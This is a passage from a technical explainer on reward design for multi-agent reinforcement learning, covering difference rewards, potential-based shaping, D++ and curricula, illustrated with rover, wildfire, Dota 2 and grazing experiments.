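where E[· | z°] is the average over everything the agent does not know. The truncated form treats unseen teammates as absent, while the estimated form uses their typical behaviour.

Suppose rover 1 cannot see rover 2, which reaches site 2 in 80 per cent of episodes. Truncated D gives rover 1 a reward of 0.5 at either site. For estimated D, the team's expected reward is 0.4 without rover 1, 0.5 if rover 1 goes to site 2 and 0.9 if it goes to site 1. Rover 1 therefore receives 0.1 at site 2 and 0.5 at site 1. Estimated D correctly favours site 1, provided that the 80 per cent is accurate. If the estimate were left over from early training, when rover 2 reached site 2 in only 10 per cent of episodes, rover 1 would receive 0.45 at site 2, almost as much as at site 1.

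Neither form is fully aligned with G. Truncated D is aligned only to the extent that the visible part of the team resembles the whole. Agogino and Tumer show how badly it can fail with a single agent moving through a sequence of states. The unknown part is then the future, so truncated D credits each move only with its immediate reward. They acknowledge that truncated D had seemed promising because of its high sensitivity. Ignoring the future is an obvious mistake in a single learner, but ignoring the unseen part of a team is much harder to notice.

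### The experiment with thirty rovers

Agogino and Tumer compared four rewards in the rover simulation. They first published the experiment in 2005 and described it more fully in a 2008 article. Thirty rovers started together near the middle of the plane and had 15 time steps, with 10 per cent noise added to their movements. Each rover's network learned by simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes to the weights and keeps some of them. Training lasted 200 episodes, and the 2008 results cover 30 trials.

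In the fixed world, fifteen sites worth 3 each were on the left of the plane and one site worth 10 was on the right, so the team had to send at least one rover away from the larger group. In the changing world, 100 sites of equal value appeared in new random places each episode, within a 70-by-70-unit square around the starting point.

The four rewards were the team reward G, a purely local reward, D, and a partial-information D. The local reward was the value of G calculated as if the rover were alone on the plane. The partial-information D counted only teammates within 10 units, the distance a rover can cover in one step. A circle of that radius has an area of 314 square units, or 2.7 per cent of the plane, which is the source of the paper's figure of about 3 per cent of the information on other rovers' locations. That figure is a share of the plane's area, so a rover may well have many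 teammates in range at the start of an episode, when all thirty are close together. Later on, a rover with nobody in range receives exactly the local reward.

The 2005 paper defines D correctly, but its simplified formula for D needs checking before reuse. The formula gives a rover the full value of every site it is closest to, leaving out what the next-closest rover would have observed. In the example at the start of this section, the nearer rover would receive 1 instead of 0.75. The simplified reward isn't aligned with the team's. Suppose a rover is the only one near a site worth 50, at a distance of 10 units, and leaves it for a site worth 100 that a teammate already observes from 10 units. If it gets within 9 units of the second site, its simplified reward rises from 0.5 to 1.23, but the team gains only 0.23 there and loses most of the 0.5 at the first site.

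Before training any rovers, Agogino and Tumer drew their maps of alignment and sensitivity for all four rewards. Each square of an alignment map has a plus sign if the reward agrees with G more often than chance and a minus sign if it agrees less often. Lighter signs mark stronger effects. In the fixed world, the local reward agreed with G best when a rover had many sites and few teammates nearby, because coordination hardly matters there. Since G is sensitive only close to sites, a rover could learn from it only after driving near one by chance. Close to sites, the partial-information D was more sensitive than the full D because it left out most of the team.

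For the local reward, an alignment map drawn over the ground itself shows a band of minus signs between the two groups of sites. A rover trained on that reward will not cross the band, even if the team needs it on the other side.

To illustrate why, suppose the fifteen sites on the left are a single point 70 units from the site on the right, and a rover is 30 units from the left group. Its local reward is 45/30² + 10/40², or about 0.056. After it drives 10 units to the right, the reward is 45/40² + 10/30², or about 0.039. If other rovers are already close to the left group and this one is the closest to the site on the right, the same move raises G by about 0.005. The local reward keeps falling until the rover is about 44 units from the left group, well over halfway across. Which side a rover ends up on therefore depends heavily on its first random movements. The partial-information D had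 two gaps in this band that a rover could cross through, and it was weakly aligned with G in the rest of the area.

The training results broadly matched the maps.

| Reward | Fixed world | Changing world |
|---|---|---|
| G | learned slowly but overtook the local reward | poor |
| Local reward | learned quickly, then levelled off at a mediocre score | worst, below random behaviour and declining with training |
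| D | very good | best |
| Partial-information D | best | close behind D |

The local reward probably failed in the changing world because the rovers all drove to the same dense patches, the same reason it failed on the token grid. Their random movements at the start of training had at least spread them out.

The partial-information D performed best in the fixed world, although it is less well aligned than the full D. Agogino and Tumer attribute this to its higher sensitivity near sites, which more than made up for the small loss of alignment. In the changing world, the partial-information D had no advantage in sensitivity, and the full D performed best. A designer can therefore accept a little misalignment to get a clearer signal, but whether this helps depends on the task.

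These are founding results, and the task suited D. One rover was enough to observe a site, and almost any movement changed G a little, so a rover's D was seldom zero for long. D performs much worse when a site needs several rovers at once. The same small group of researchers developed the reward, the simulation and the two measures. Their follow-up, *Efficient Reward Functions for Adaptive Multi-rover Systems*, reports that agent-specific rewards of this kind outperformed G by up to 400 per cent.

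### What later work found

D leaves every teammate where it was, but rovers react to teammates they can see. Suppose rover 2 is heading for site 2 and turns back because it sees rover 1 there. Removing rover 1 from the record leaves site 2 unobserved, so rover 1 earns 0.5. If rover 1 had really been absent, rover 2 would have observed the site and the team would have scored the same. The alignment proof fails here because rover 1 has affected the subtracted term. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) covers this case with a broader definition that resets everything the agent's behaviour affects, including its teammates' later actions. This restores the alignment, but if an agent affects nearly everyone, little is left to subtract and the reward is almost the same as G.

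Calculating D separately at each time step creates another difficulty. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) combine the aristocrat version with policy-gradient learning. At each step they subtract the average reward over the agent's possible actions, so they don't have to choose a default action. They report significantly better results than other policy-gradient methods for teams, particularly with more agents. They also offer a proof that the subtraction doesn't change the expected update and that learning therefore converges to a local optimum of the team's return.

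The proof covers only the reward at the current step, but an action also affects which states the agent reaches later. Suppose a single agent first turns left or right, with no immediate reward. On the right, every action at the next step gives a reward of 1, and on the left every action gives 0. The agent should turn right, but the difference between its reward and the average over its actions is 1 − 1 = 0 on the right and 0 − 0 = 0 on the left, so it has no reason to prefer either. In general, these later differences average to zero in whatever state the agent reaches, so in expectation it learns only from the immediate effect of each action. This may do little harm when every move changes the reward immediately, as in the 2004 rover simulation, but a rover would not learn to turn at step 5 to reach a site at step 40. Subtracting the reward without the agent instead avoids the problem in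 this example, since the difference on the right is then 1 − 0 = 1.

The most direct recent test of D used a wildfire simulator. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) trained teams of four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft to contain a fire that spreads at random over a grid of 64 by 64 cells. To calculate an agent's D, the simulator replays one step without the water or fire break the agent has just placed. The agent's reward is the amount of burning that its work prevented in that step. If it treats the same cells in the same way as a teammate, both receive 0, like two rovers at one site.

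Moghaddasi kept the learning algorithm the same and changed only the reward. He measured performance with a burn score based on how long each cell burned, averaged over the map, so a lower score is better.

| Reward | Standard rules | Two rules changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Local reward for work at the fire's edge | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| D, by replaying one step | 20.9% | 11.3% |

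The changed rules made ground crews carry and refill their water, and allowed fire breaks to start from burned ground. Each reward had eight training runs, and D beat both alternatives in all eight matched pairs under either set of rules. This is good evidence that D can help outside the rover simulation and with a modern learning algorithm. Under the standard rules, the local reward also beat the shared one in all eight pairs, so part of the improvement comes from giving each agent its own reward. The counterfactual calculation then reduced burning further under those rules, by about twice as much as the switch from the shared reward to the local one.

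The replay has to use the same random events as the original step. An agent's effect in a single step is tiny compared with the luck of how the fire spreads, so if the random events differ, D mostly reflects luck. When Moghaddasi used different random draws for the fire's spread in the two versions, the variance of D was 934 times larger than with shared draws, and 47 per cent of the values were negative. With shared draws, no values were negative, as expected in a simulation where fighting the fire never makes it worse.

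Replaying only one step keeps the amount of computation low but misses some of an agent's effects. Building a fire break earns no reward for the spread it blocks several steps later. The replay also leaves unchanged the agents' positions and which actions the simulator allowed. A ground crew that stands too close to an aircraft's target prevents the drop, but the replay removes only the crew's work, not its presence, so the crew is not penalized for the burning that follows. A full difference reward would be negative in that case. The reward that performed best in this experiment is thus only an approximation to D, as the partial-information version was for the rovers.

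Calculating D exactly takes one evaluation of G for what happened and one more for each agent. For thirty rovers, that means 31 evaluations of a simple formula on recorded positions, which takes almost no computation. Without such a formula, each evaluation may require a separate simulation. Moghaddasi mentions earlier air traffic work in which Tumer and Agogino reran their simulator for every agent. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accepts that agents can be removed one at a time in air traffic, but warns that this may be impossible in general. A team in the real world cannot rerun the same events with one agent removed.

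If replays are impossible, a model can estimate what they would have shown. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train models to predict how a recorded episode would have changed if an agent had acted differently while all the chance events stayed the same. They prove that such a model can be easier to learn than one that predicts episodes from scratch if the effects of actions are more predictable than the environment. Their theory is for a single agent. For a team, the model would have to learn how much of the record depends on each member, including how its teammates would have reacted.

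## Adding local hints to the team reward

The difference reward D measures how much a rover's work mattered, but it doesn't help the rover find its first site. When the team reward G counts only observed sites, a rover's D is 0 until it reaches one. A local reward for getting closer to a site gives the rover a signal at every step. Designers therefore often add local rewards to the team reward as hints, but they then have to keep the hints from changing where the rover ends up.

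Hints mainly save training time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system trained to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI's researchers rewarded the system for winning, but also for gold, experience points, health and damage to enemy buildings. In a small-scale experiment, they removed every reward except the one for winning or losing. The heroes still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but they needed much more training.

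### Weighted sums

The obvious way to add a hint is to pay each rover its local reward plus w times G, where w is a weight that the designer picks. With the illustrative numbers from the two-rover example, rover 1 then compares these totals:

| Rover 1 | Rover 2 goes to site 2 | Rover 2 stays put |
|---|---|---|
| site 2 | 7 + 0.5w | 7 + 0.5w |
| site 1 | 2 + w | 2 + 0.5w |

If rover 2 goes to site 2, rover 1 prefers site 1 only when w is greater than 10. If rover 2 stays put, site 2 is worth five points more to rover 1 regardless of w, so changing w can't make rover 1 choose site 1. If rover 2 reaches site 2 in a fraction p of episodes, the threshold for w is 10/p. Early in training, when p might be 0.1, w would have to exceed 100.

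The threshold of 10 is the local reward that rover 1 loses (5) divided by what the team gains (0.5). Each sacrifice that the team needs has its own ratio, and w must exceed the largest of them. A very large weight would do so but would also add noise to each rover's reward. At w = 100, each observed site is worth 50 points to every rover, so rover 1's reward jumps by 50 whenever rover 2 reaches site 2, unless rover 1 is already there. That jump is ten times the 5-point gap in local reward between the two sites, so the noise can obscure the hint. Using D in place of G would remove some of that noise but wouldn't lower the threshold, because D and G change by the same amount when rover 1 changes its plan.

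Khadka and colleagues tried a range of weights on rovers without success, as a later section describes. *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) reports a similar failure in the video game StarCraft. The agents controlled three marines, and the true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The hint rewarded damage done to the enemy but not staying alive. Agents trained on the true reward alone learned little because wins were too rare. Those trained on the hint alone, or on either of two sums of the hint and the true reward, won about half their games. Yang and colleagues don't give the weights they used, so a better weight may exist.

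### Changing the mixture during training

A designer can also start with mostly individual rewards and move towards shared ones. OpenAI Five did this with a setting called team spirit, written τ. If hero i earns an individual reward ρᵢ and the average over its team is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the average.

The earlier two-token example shows how this changes the reward for a sacrifice. If agent 2 takes the token worth 10, agent 1 gets nothing, and agent 2 receives 10(1 − τ) + 5τ. If agent 2 takes the token worth 5 and leaves the larger one to agent 1, it receives 5(1 − τ) + 7.5τ. Agent 2 therefore receives more by making the sacrifice when τ exceeds 2/3.

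OpenAI's researchers eventually wanted the heroes to share rewards fully (τ = 1), but a low τ gave each hero a less noisy signal while it was learning to fight. Their comparison of fixed values covers only early training. A τ of 0 was best at the very start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. They expected 1 to be best later but didn't test it in that comparison. When they retrained the system from scratch, they started at 0.3 and began raising τ to 0.8 after 13 days. They had planned to go on to 1, but the new system matched the original's skill first. Several other settings changed during the same run, so it doesn't isolate the effect of τ.

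Sharing individual rewards helps only if their sum reflects the team's goal. In the example of two rovers on a line from the section on checking local rewards, each rover's reward is minus its distance to the nearest site. If both drive to site 2, their totals are −1 and −1, averaging −1. If rover 1 drives to site 1 instead, the totals are −6 and −1, averaging −3.5, so even at τ = 1, rover 1 would go to site 2.

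### Sharing within smaller groups

Averaging rewards over the whole team again leaves each agent with little influence on its own reward. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) studies how many agents should share rewards. Its simplest environment has a switch and a place where agents can collect a reward r, but only after some agent has visited the switch. Visiting the switch earns no reward, so a lone learner has trouble discovering that it matters. If n agents split their rewards equally, an agent at the switch receives at least r/n whenever a teammate collects. More teammates make this more likely, but they also make the average less dependent on what any one agent does.

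In a four-place version of this world, a single agent earned 25.2 per cent of the best possible reward and a pair earned 66.5 per cent. In Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, the average reward was highest with two or four agents, half of them cleaning and half picking. With six agents, three became cleaners, and two of those worked on the same stretch of river.

Radke and colleagues explain the decline by proving that the shared average approaches a constant as n grows. That can't be the whole explanation, since multiplying the average by n would restore its spread. Learning would still be harder in a larger group because each agent's own contribution shrinks relative to the variation its teammates cause, as in the earlier calculation for 30 rovers. In these two experiments, the whole population formed one group, so a larger group also meant more agents in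 the world. The results support sharing rewards among a few agents, but the experiments didn't test whether a fixed team of 30 rovers would do better split into ten groups of three.

### Potential-based shaping

A hint can harm even a single learner. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. The designers added a reward for every time step the program stayed upright, and it learned to ride in circles.

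Potential-based shaping prevents this by paying for changes. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the learner's discount factor. Without discounting, the rewards along a path add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₖ) − Φ(sₖ₋₁)] = Φ(sₖ) − Φ(s₀)

The terms for all states between the first and last cancel. A path that returns to its starting state therefore earns no extra reward, so an agent can no longer collect extra reward by riding in circles.

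For a rover, the potential can be minus the distance to the nearest site. Suppose site 2 is three units to the right of rover 1 and site 1 is five units to its left, and the rover moves one unit per step for five steps.

| Rover 1's plan | Distance to the nearest site | Hint at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| go to site 2 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1, +1, +1, 0, 0 | 3 |
| go to site 1 | 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | −1, +1, +1, +1, +1 | 3 |
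| stay put | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Rover 1 gains 3 whichever site it ends on, so the hint no longer favours the nearer one. If the hint had instead been minus the distance at every step, the totals would have been −3 for site 2 and −10 for site 1. With the potential-based version, any positive weight on G makes site 1 the better choice when rover 2 is at site 2. If rover 2 does not move, the two sites tie. The first step towards site 1 still reduces the reward by 1, so a learner has to take later steps into account to benefit from the cancellation.

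The hint therefore has to use the learner's discount factor. If the learner discounts with γ = 0.5 but the designer leaves γ out of the hint, site 2 is worth 1.75 and site 1 is worth −0.06, slightly less than staying put. When the hint includes γ = 0.5, both sites are worth 3 again.

In the table, driving to a site still scores higher than staying put. This helps here but would do harm if the team needed a rover to finish far from any site, such as at a relay point. The formal guarantee therefore requires a potential of zero at the end of every episode. Devlin and colleagues ensure this by adding one last move to an end state with potential 0. Rover 1 then receives 0 − (−3) = 3 for that move if it stayed put and 0 if it reached a site, so all three plans total 3.

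A hint that adds the same total reward to every plan can still help because of its timing. For Q-learning, it has the same effect as starting the learner's estimates at Φ(s) instead of zero. The rover begins with higher estimates near sites, explores there first, and corrects the estimates from experience. Evolutionary search doesn't benefit this way if it ranks policies by their undiscounted total for the episode, since the hint adds the same 3 to every total.

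### What the guarantee covers

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that a potential-based hint leaves a single agent's best policy unchanged. Adding the hint lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking does not change. They also proved that no other form of hint is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

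With several learners, the corresponding result concerns Nash equilibria, which are sets of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) showed that potential-based shaping keeps the same set of equilibria, even if only some agents receive hints. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proved this independently, and also proved that a hint without the potential form can change the equilibria in some games.

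This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single agent. A bad potential would only slow a single learner down, but with several agents, shaping may change which equilibrium they reach. Under G, the two rovers can settle on observing both sites or get stuck at a score of 0.5, with rover 1 at site 2 and rover 2 at home. Shaping removes neither equilibrium. A hint that moves rover 2 towards site 2 early in training makes the better outcome more likely, but a hint that keeps it at home could leave the team at 0.5 permanently.

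Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Credit Assignment in Stochastic Resource Management Games*, tested good and bad hints on a shared pasture. Each of 20 agents chose how many animals to graze, up to six, and the pasture could feed 80. Beyond that number, every animal gained less value. A "fair" hint favoured four animals per agent and a "greedy" one favoured six. Each came in two forms, with a potential that depended on the state or on the chosen action as well. These are averages over the last 2,000 of 20,000 training episodes, in the version with one decision per episode:

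| Reward | Hint | Value produced |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | none | $79,367 |
| Team reward | greedy, by state | $79,309 |
| Team reward | greedy, by action | $65,744 |
| Local reward | none | $51,617 |
| Local reward | fair, by state | $52,456 |
| Local reward | fair, by action | $79,559 |

The best possible value was $80,000, and agents that chose at random produced $59,925. The greedy hint by action cost the team about $13,600, so a bad potential can substantially reduce performance. The fair hint by state made almost no difference to agents using the local reward. The theory predicts this because shaping keeps the equilibria of any reward it is added to, including a misaligned one.

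The last row is harder to explain, because fair grazing is not an equilibrium of the local reward. When every agent grazes four animals, each earns $4,000, but an agent that switched to six would earn $5,820, so the agents should have abandoned fair grazing. Perhaps they hadn't finished learning, or perhaps the action-based hint changed their objective in practice. The proof that Mannion and colleagues cite for the action-based form covers only single learners. A hint of this kind is not a reliable way to repair a selfish reward.

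### Combining shaping with the difference reward

D reduces the noise from teammates, and a shaping potential can guide an agent through states where D is zero, so it makes sense to use them together. Devlin and colleagues (2014) tested the sum, D + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), in two tasks with 30 runs each.

In the first, 100 agents chose among five sections of a beach, each most enjoyable with seven people. The team did best by crowding 72 agents onto one section and leaving seven on each of the others. The hint assigned every agent to a section according to the agent's number. With one decision per episode, agents on D plus this hint converged 23.8 times faster than agents on D alone. Ordinary hints can't be expected to match that speedup, because this one nearly specified the solution. A hint that drew agents to slightly overcrowded sections lowered the final score, though bad hints did less harm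 to agents on D than to agents on G.

The second task was closer to the rover simulation. Four agents started near the centre of a grid with four sites near its corners, and only the best observation of each site counted. One site, picked at random for each run, was worth 5 and the others 1. The potential was the distance from the centre. On a grid of 10 by 10 squares, D and the local reward did equally well, and D with the hint beat both. On a grid of 100 by 100, D alone did worse than the local reward, but adding the hint raised its score by 196 per cent.

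Agents could not observe a site from more than 10 squares away, so on the large grid D was often zero and the agents needed a reason to travel. Devlin and colleagues say the hint contained no knowledge of where the sites were, but it suited a layout with the agents in the middle and the sites at the edges. If the sites had been near the centre, it would have sent the agents the wrong way.

They also tried a potential that needs no knowledge of the task: G(z₋ᵢ), the team reward without agent i. Adding it to G consistently beat using G alone, but did worse than D with a hand-made hint. Because this potential depends on the teammates, it changes while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko's *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* extended the guarantee to such potentials, provided the value used when the agent enters a state is used again when it leaves, since otherwise the terms don't cancel.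 Combining this potential with D usually did worse than D alone, because both carry the same information and the combination only adds noise.

### Keeping the hint out of the objective

Yang and colleagues keep the hints separate from the true reward. Each agent learns one policy for the true reward and one for each hint. Another policy, the controller, chooses which of these acts at each step, and it learns only from the true reward. All the policies learn from the same experience, including actions that other policies chose. A policy trained on a hint can therefore lead the agent to useful situations early on, and the controller can stop using it later. Yang and colleagues argue that this preserves the convergence properties of the underlying learning algorithm, so it adds no bias, but it doesn't add any guarantee that the algorithm lacked.

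This method won nearly all its games with either of two learning algorithms in the StarCraft task where the weighted sums won about half. An earlier method, which also trains separate policies for individual and team rewards, did equally well with the one algorithm it was tested with. The test used a single small map, and the hint was already good enough to win half the time. If no policy ever earned the true reward, the controller would have no basis for choosing among them.

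### Signs of a bad hint

The clearest sign that a local reward is misaligned is that it rises during training while the team reward stays flat or falls. A designer can see this only by recording the two separately, because their sum may still rise. On the shared pasture, agents trained on the local reward did well at first, but as they learned to graze more animals, they ended up producing less than agents choosing actions at random.

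The team can also improve without earning more reward from the hints. While debugging OpenAI Five, a researcher found that setting 128 of its learned parameters to zero let it win about 55 per cent of games against the unmodified version. Its total detailed reward stayed about the same, which is probably why training hadn't found the improvement.

Odd group behaviour is another reason to look at the hints. At one stage, OpenAI's heroes all moved together along one of the game's three lanes, which worked well in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two. The researchers added a penalty for leaving assigned lanes, but when they later compared training with and without these assignments, they found that the assignments helped little. A hint that seems necessary is therefore worth testing by removing it.

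Potential-based hints allow an exact check of the code. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the discounted sum of the hints must equal −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. If it doesn't, the code probably uses the wrong discount factor or omits the final move.

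## Rewarding tasks that need several rovers at once

The difference reward D works well when one rover can observe a site alone, but it gives an untrained team almost nothing to learn from when a site needs several. Suppose a site worth 6 has a coupling of three, so the team earns 6 if at least three rovers observe it together and 0 otherwise. The first two rovers to arrive don't change the team reward G, so each earns a D of 0, the same as if it had stayed at the start. When a third arrives, G rises to 6, and each of the three earns a D of 6 because removing any one of them would return G to 0. If a fourth joins them, all four earn a D of 0 because removing any one would still leave three.

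D is therefore positive only when exactly three rovers are at the site, whereas G is positive for three or more. Removing the noise from teammates doesn't help, because G is nearly always 0. If each untrained rover spends a tenth of its time at the site, independently of the others, a team of three is there together a thousandth of the time, and a team of six a millionth. Spare rovers greatly improve the odds. In a team of 15, at least six are at the site about 1/450 of the time. Hints based on distance bring rovers to sites, but rovers spread over the plane may then gather in ones and twos at the sites nearest them.

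### Adding imagined partners

D compares what happened with a world in which the rover is missing. Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, proposed a second comparison, with a world that contains extra copies of the rover:

D++ᵢ(n) = [G(z₊ₙ) − G(z)] / n

where z is the state of the team, and z₊ₙ is the same state with n copies of rover i added at rover i's position. Dividing by n makes the reward larger when fewer partners are missing. Setting n to −1, which means taking the rover itself away, turns the formula back into D.

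The designer also needs a rule for choosing n. Zerbel and Tumer (2020), in *The Power of Suggestion*, give this procedure for each rover:

1. Calculate D.
2. Calculate D++ with N − 1 copies, the largest number allowed. If the result is no greater than D, pay the rover D and stop.
3. Otherwise try one copy, then two, and so on. Pay the first value of D++ that is greater than the value before it.
4. If no value qualifies, pay D.

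With zero copies the formula gives 0/0, so step 3 works only if the starting value counts as 0. For the site worth 6 with a coupling of three, and N = 3, the procedure gives these rewards:

| Rovers at the site | G | D | D++ with one copy | D++ with two copies | Reward to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

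A lone rover needs two copies to complete the observation, so it earns 6/2 = 3. Two rovers need only one more copy, so each earns 6. Once three rovers are there, extra copies add nothing and D++ falls to 0, so the procedure has to fall back on D. The last row shows that D++ doesn't solve crowding.

In a workshop talk, Rahmattalabi and colleagues stated a shorter rule, which adds copies until the reward is no longer zero and then gives the rover the higher of D and D++. The two rules agree in this example, but they can differ depending on how N is defined. Zerbel and Tumer define N as the number of rovers in the team, while Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer (2019), in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, define it as the number that the coupling requires. Suppose a rover in a team of 30 is alone at the site worth 6 and has a D of 0.5 from elsewhere in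 the episode. With N = 3, step 2 compares 3 with 0.5 and continues, so the rover receives 3. With N = 30, it compares 6/29, or about 0.21, with 0.5 and stops, so the rover receives 0.5 and gets no credit for reaching the site. The shorter rule gives the rover 3 regardless of team size.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ with 12 rovers and ten sites, at couplings of three and six. They also tested teams of nine rovers of three types with 15 sites. Each site needed either one rover of each type, or three of one type and one of each of the others. They report that D++ outperformed both G and D. For the mixed teams, they plotted the score against the number of evaluations of G, which is sensible because D++ needs more of them. With 12 rovers and a coupling of six, the four-step procedure can take 73 evaluations per episode, compared with 13 for D.

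All of these evaluations require a formula or simulator that can score a team with extra members. In *Gaussian Processes as Multiagent Reward Models*, Dixit, Airiau and Tumer note that reward shaping often requires knowing the form of the reward function and the state of the whole system, and they replace the formula with a learned model. D++ also assumes that a copy of the rover is a useful partner and that copies don't get in each other's way. Both assumptions are harmless for identical rovers on an open plane, but a second crane may not help a crane that needs a truck.

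### Partners who never come

D++ isn't aligned with G. Two rovers at a site that needs three earn 6 each while the team earns nothing, and neither earns any more when the third arrives. If the third never comes, they have no reason to leave for a site where they could be useful, unless they would earn more than 6 there.

Zerbel and Tumer illustrate this with structures that need a rover on every side. A rover alone at a six-sided structure needs five partners, and a rover alone at a triangular one needs two. D++ rewards both rovers, although five partners are much less likely to arrive than two. Dividing by n corrects for only a small part of this difference. If the structures have equal value, the rover at the triangle receives 2.5 times as much reward as the other. But if each rover is in the right place a tenth of the time, as assumed earlier, two particular partners are a thousand times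 more likely to be there than five.

The reward can even draw a rover away from a successful team. In Zerbel and Tumer's first experiment, three rovers had time to reach only one of two sites on opposite sides of the plane. The sites were worth 10 and 4, and each needed all three rovers. Their G also divides a site's value by the rovers' average distance from it, which can be ignored here. If all three go to the site worth 4, each earns a D of 4. A rover that instead went alone to the site worth 10 would earn 10/2 = 5, gaining 1 point while the team's score fell from 4 to 0.

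In this experiment the misalignment was probably useful. Under G or D, a team that has settled on the smaller site is stuck, because no rover gains by leaving alone. Under D++, one rover gains by leaving, and the others then gain by following it. Once all three are at the larger site, each earns 10 and would earn only 4/2 = 2 by leaving. This fits Zerbel and Tumer's results, in which teams trained with D++ either failed to coordinate or went to the larger site, and none settled on the smaller one. If the other two rovers had been unable to reach the larger site, the same incentive would have led the first rover to leave anyway, and the team would have lost its 4 points without gaining anything.

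### Letting a supervisor choose the partners

To address this, Zerbel and Tumer let a supervisor, either a person or a program, supply the imagined partners in step 3. The supervisor needs a preference among the sites, but it doesn't need to know how a rover should drive or where the other rovers are. When a rover finds a preferred site, the supervisor suggests partners that can complete the observation, and the rover earns the usual D++ reward. At other sites it suggests "null" partners, which contribute nothing, so the reward for waiting there is 0.

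In the experiment with three rovers, Zerbel and Tumer trained 30 teams with each kind of suggestion. Suggestions favouring the site worth 10 led every team there, and suggestions favouring the site worth 4 led 83 per cent of teams there. The harder version had six rovers and a coupling of six. Teams trained on G or D never coordinated, and teams trained on D++ alone mostly ended up divided between the two sites. Teams given suggestions coordinated more often. Those directed to the site worth 4 scored slightly higher on average than teams trained on D++ alone. Since the D++ teams succeeded only at the site worth 10, they probably failed in more than half of their runs.

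A third experiment had five sites, again with six rovers and a coupling of six. D++ alone failed to establish coordination. Suggestions produced some coordination, but the average score was almost the same whether the supervisor favoured sites worth more than 5 or the less valuable ones, evidently because the rovers had so much difficulty getting all six to the same site.

The supervisor effectively designs the reward, since a rover that finds the larger site alone receives 5 from one supervisor and 0 from the other. Zerbel and Tumer emphasise that suggestions change the team's behaviour without changing the reward function, but this is true only of the formula. A mistaken preference therefore misleads the team as a misaligned reward would. In the first experiment, the supervisor that favoured the smaller site reliably trained teams to collect 4 points when 10 were available.

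### Estimating which partners a site needs

Copies of a rover are the wrong partners if a site needs different kinds of rover. Dixit and colleagues therefore have each rover learn which types to imagine. It starts with a number αᵢ for each type i, which expresses how strongly it expects that type to be useful. It then counts how often partners of each type produced a reward, cᵢ, and estimates the usefulness of type i as

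(cᵢ + αᵢ) / (n + Σα)

where n is the number of partners sampled so far. For the estimates to add up to 1, n has to count only the partners that produced a reward, although the paper describes it as the total. For example, suppose that there are three types, every α is 1, and seven of ten successful partners were of type B. The estimate for type B is 8/13, or 62 per cent. If the rover had started with an α of 100 for type A, the estimate would be only 8/112, or 7 per cent.

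The rover chooses a type by sampling from the probabilities consistent with its experience, rather than always picking the type with the highest estimate, so it continues to try other types while the evidence is limited. Dixit and colleagues draw these samples with a general-purpose simulation method. With their starting distribution, the Dirichlet, an exact formula exists, and sampling directly would take less computation.

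In a test with three rover types and a coupling of three, learned partners gave a team score over 40 per cent higher than random partners, while ordinary D++ failed to produce coordination. The learned version still performed well with up to 15 types. Scores with random partners fell quickly as types were added, and those with ordinary D++ fell almost to zero beyond nine types. In teams with only one type, all three versions did equally well, as expected.

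The failure of ordinary D++ is hard to reconcile with the good results that Rahmattalabi and colleagues reported for mixed teams, unless their version also imagined partners of other types. The belief-based method also failed when Dixit and colleagues gave rovers a strong but wrong initial belief. The estimates stayed at about one-third for all three types and never reached the true values, so the rovers learned nothing about which partner to choose. A weak initial belief is a safer default because a few observations will correct it.

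### Starting with an easier version

A designer who can't compute G for imaginary teams may still be able to make the real task easier at first. A curriculum does this through a series of increasingly difficult training tasks, each starting from the policies learned in the previous one. In *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer (2019) trained 30 rovers to observe eight sites with a coupling of six. They used evolutionary search to find the policies, with a separate population of 50 networks for each rover.

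One curriculum raised the coupling. The rovers trained for 250 generations at a coupling of one and another 250 at two, then for 500 generations each at three, four and five, before moving on to six. The other kept the coupling at six and enlarged the world, from 10 units across to 50 in steps of 10. When the sites are close to the starting area, six rovers are much more likely to end up at one by accident. Each figure is the average of 50 runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval:

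| Training | Rovers learn from G | Rovers learn from D |
|---|---|---|
| Final task from the start | 0 | 0 |
| Rising coupling | 9 ± 1.0 | 14.0 ± 0.84 |
| Growing world | 10 ± 1.1 | 14 ± 1.0 |

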